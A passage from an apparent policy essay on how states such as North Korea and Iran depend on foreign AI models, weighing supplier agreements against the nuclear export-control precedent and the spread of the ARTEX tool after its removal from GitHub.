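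The companies that publish these reports have a commercial interest in them too. Microsoft and Google sell security products, and a vivid account of an enemy's use of AI advertises both the danger and the company's vigilance. This is a reason to doubt the companies' broad claims, such as Anthropic's claim that AI has changed the scale of North Korean job fraud, more than specific claims that would be embarrassing to get wrong.

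### Limiting what borrowers can get

A state that relies on other countries' AI is vulnerable to decisions it has no part in. If the United States and China agreed not to release models with certain hacking abilities, North Korea and Iran would lose some access. Limits accepted only by the main suppliers could therefore affect all five states, and such an agreement seems more achievable than persuading North Korea to sign a treaty.

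Nuclear export controls are a precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and other exporters agreed on common rules for what they would sell. The rules made bombs harder to build but had gaps. North Korea got help enriching uranium from A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan, which was not part of the agreement.

Software is harder to control than centrifuges because it is so easy to copy. ARTEX's code disappeared from the sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that a later count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after that date. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, but removing the original clearly didn't stop the spread. An agreement between suppliers would have to apply before a model is released, and it could not affect the models that North Korea and Iran have already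 downloaded.
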